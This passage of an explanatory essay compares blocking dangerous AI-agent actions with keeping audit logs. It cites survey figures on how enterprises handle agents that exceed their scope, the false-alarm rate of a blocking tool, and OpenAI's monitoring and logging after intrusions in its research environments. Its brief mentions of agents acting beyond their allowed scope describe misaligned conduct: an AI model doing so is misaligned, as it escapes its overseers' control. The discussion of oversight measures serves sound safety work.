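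Someone who cares more about preventing harm could object that a company should spend first on blocking dangerous actions, because even a perfect log doesn't bring back the invoice list. Surapani and colleagues, who also want audit records, name runtime enforcement as one of the main unresolved gaps. Automatic blocking seems uncommon. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that when an agent exceeds its scope, 38 percent of respondents require human approval, 24 percent require a log entry and only 11 percent block the action automatically.

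OpenAI's response to the Australian intrusions was also largely preventive. It blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplied web pages from stored copies, expanded its monitoring, and paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models.

Nian and colleagues reply that blocking and auditing support each other, because the checkpoint that stops a call can also record the decision. Aegis, the program whose delay they measured, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 false alarms, and its staff would need records to correct them. The test also can't show how well Aegis handles attacks outside the prepared set.

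The case for blocking first is convincing for emails, payments and deletions, since nobody can reliably undo them. But a company can write a precise rule only against behavior it has thought of. Because OpenAI had kept the records of those runs, it could search them in August for intrusions it hadn't anticipated in June.
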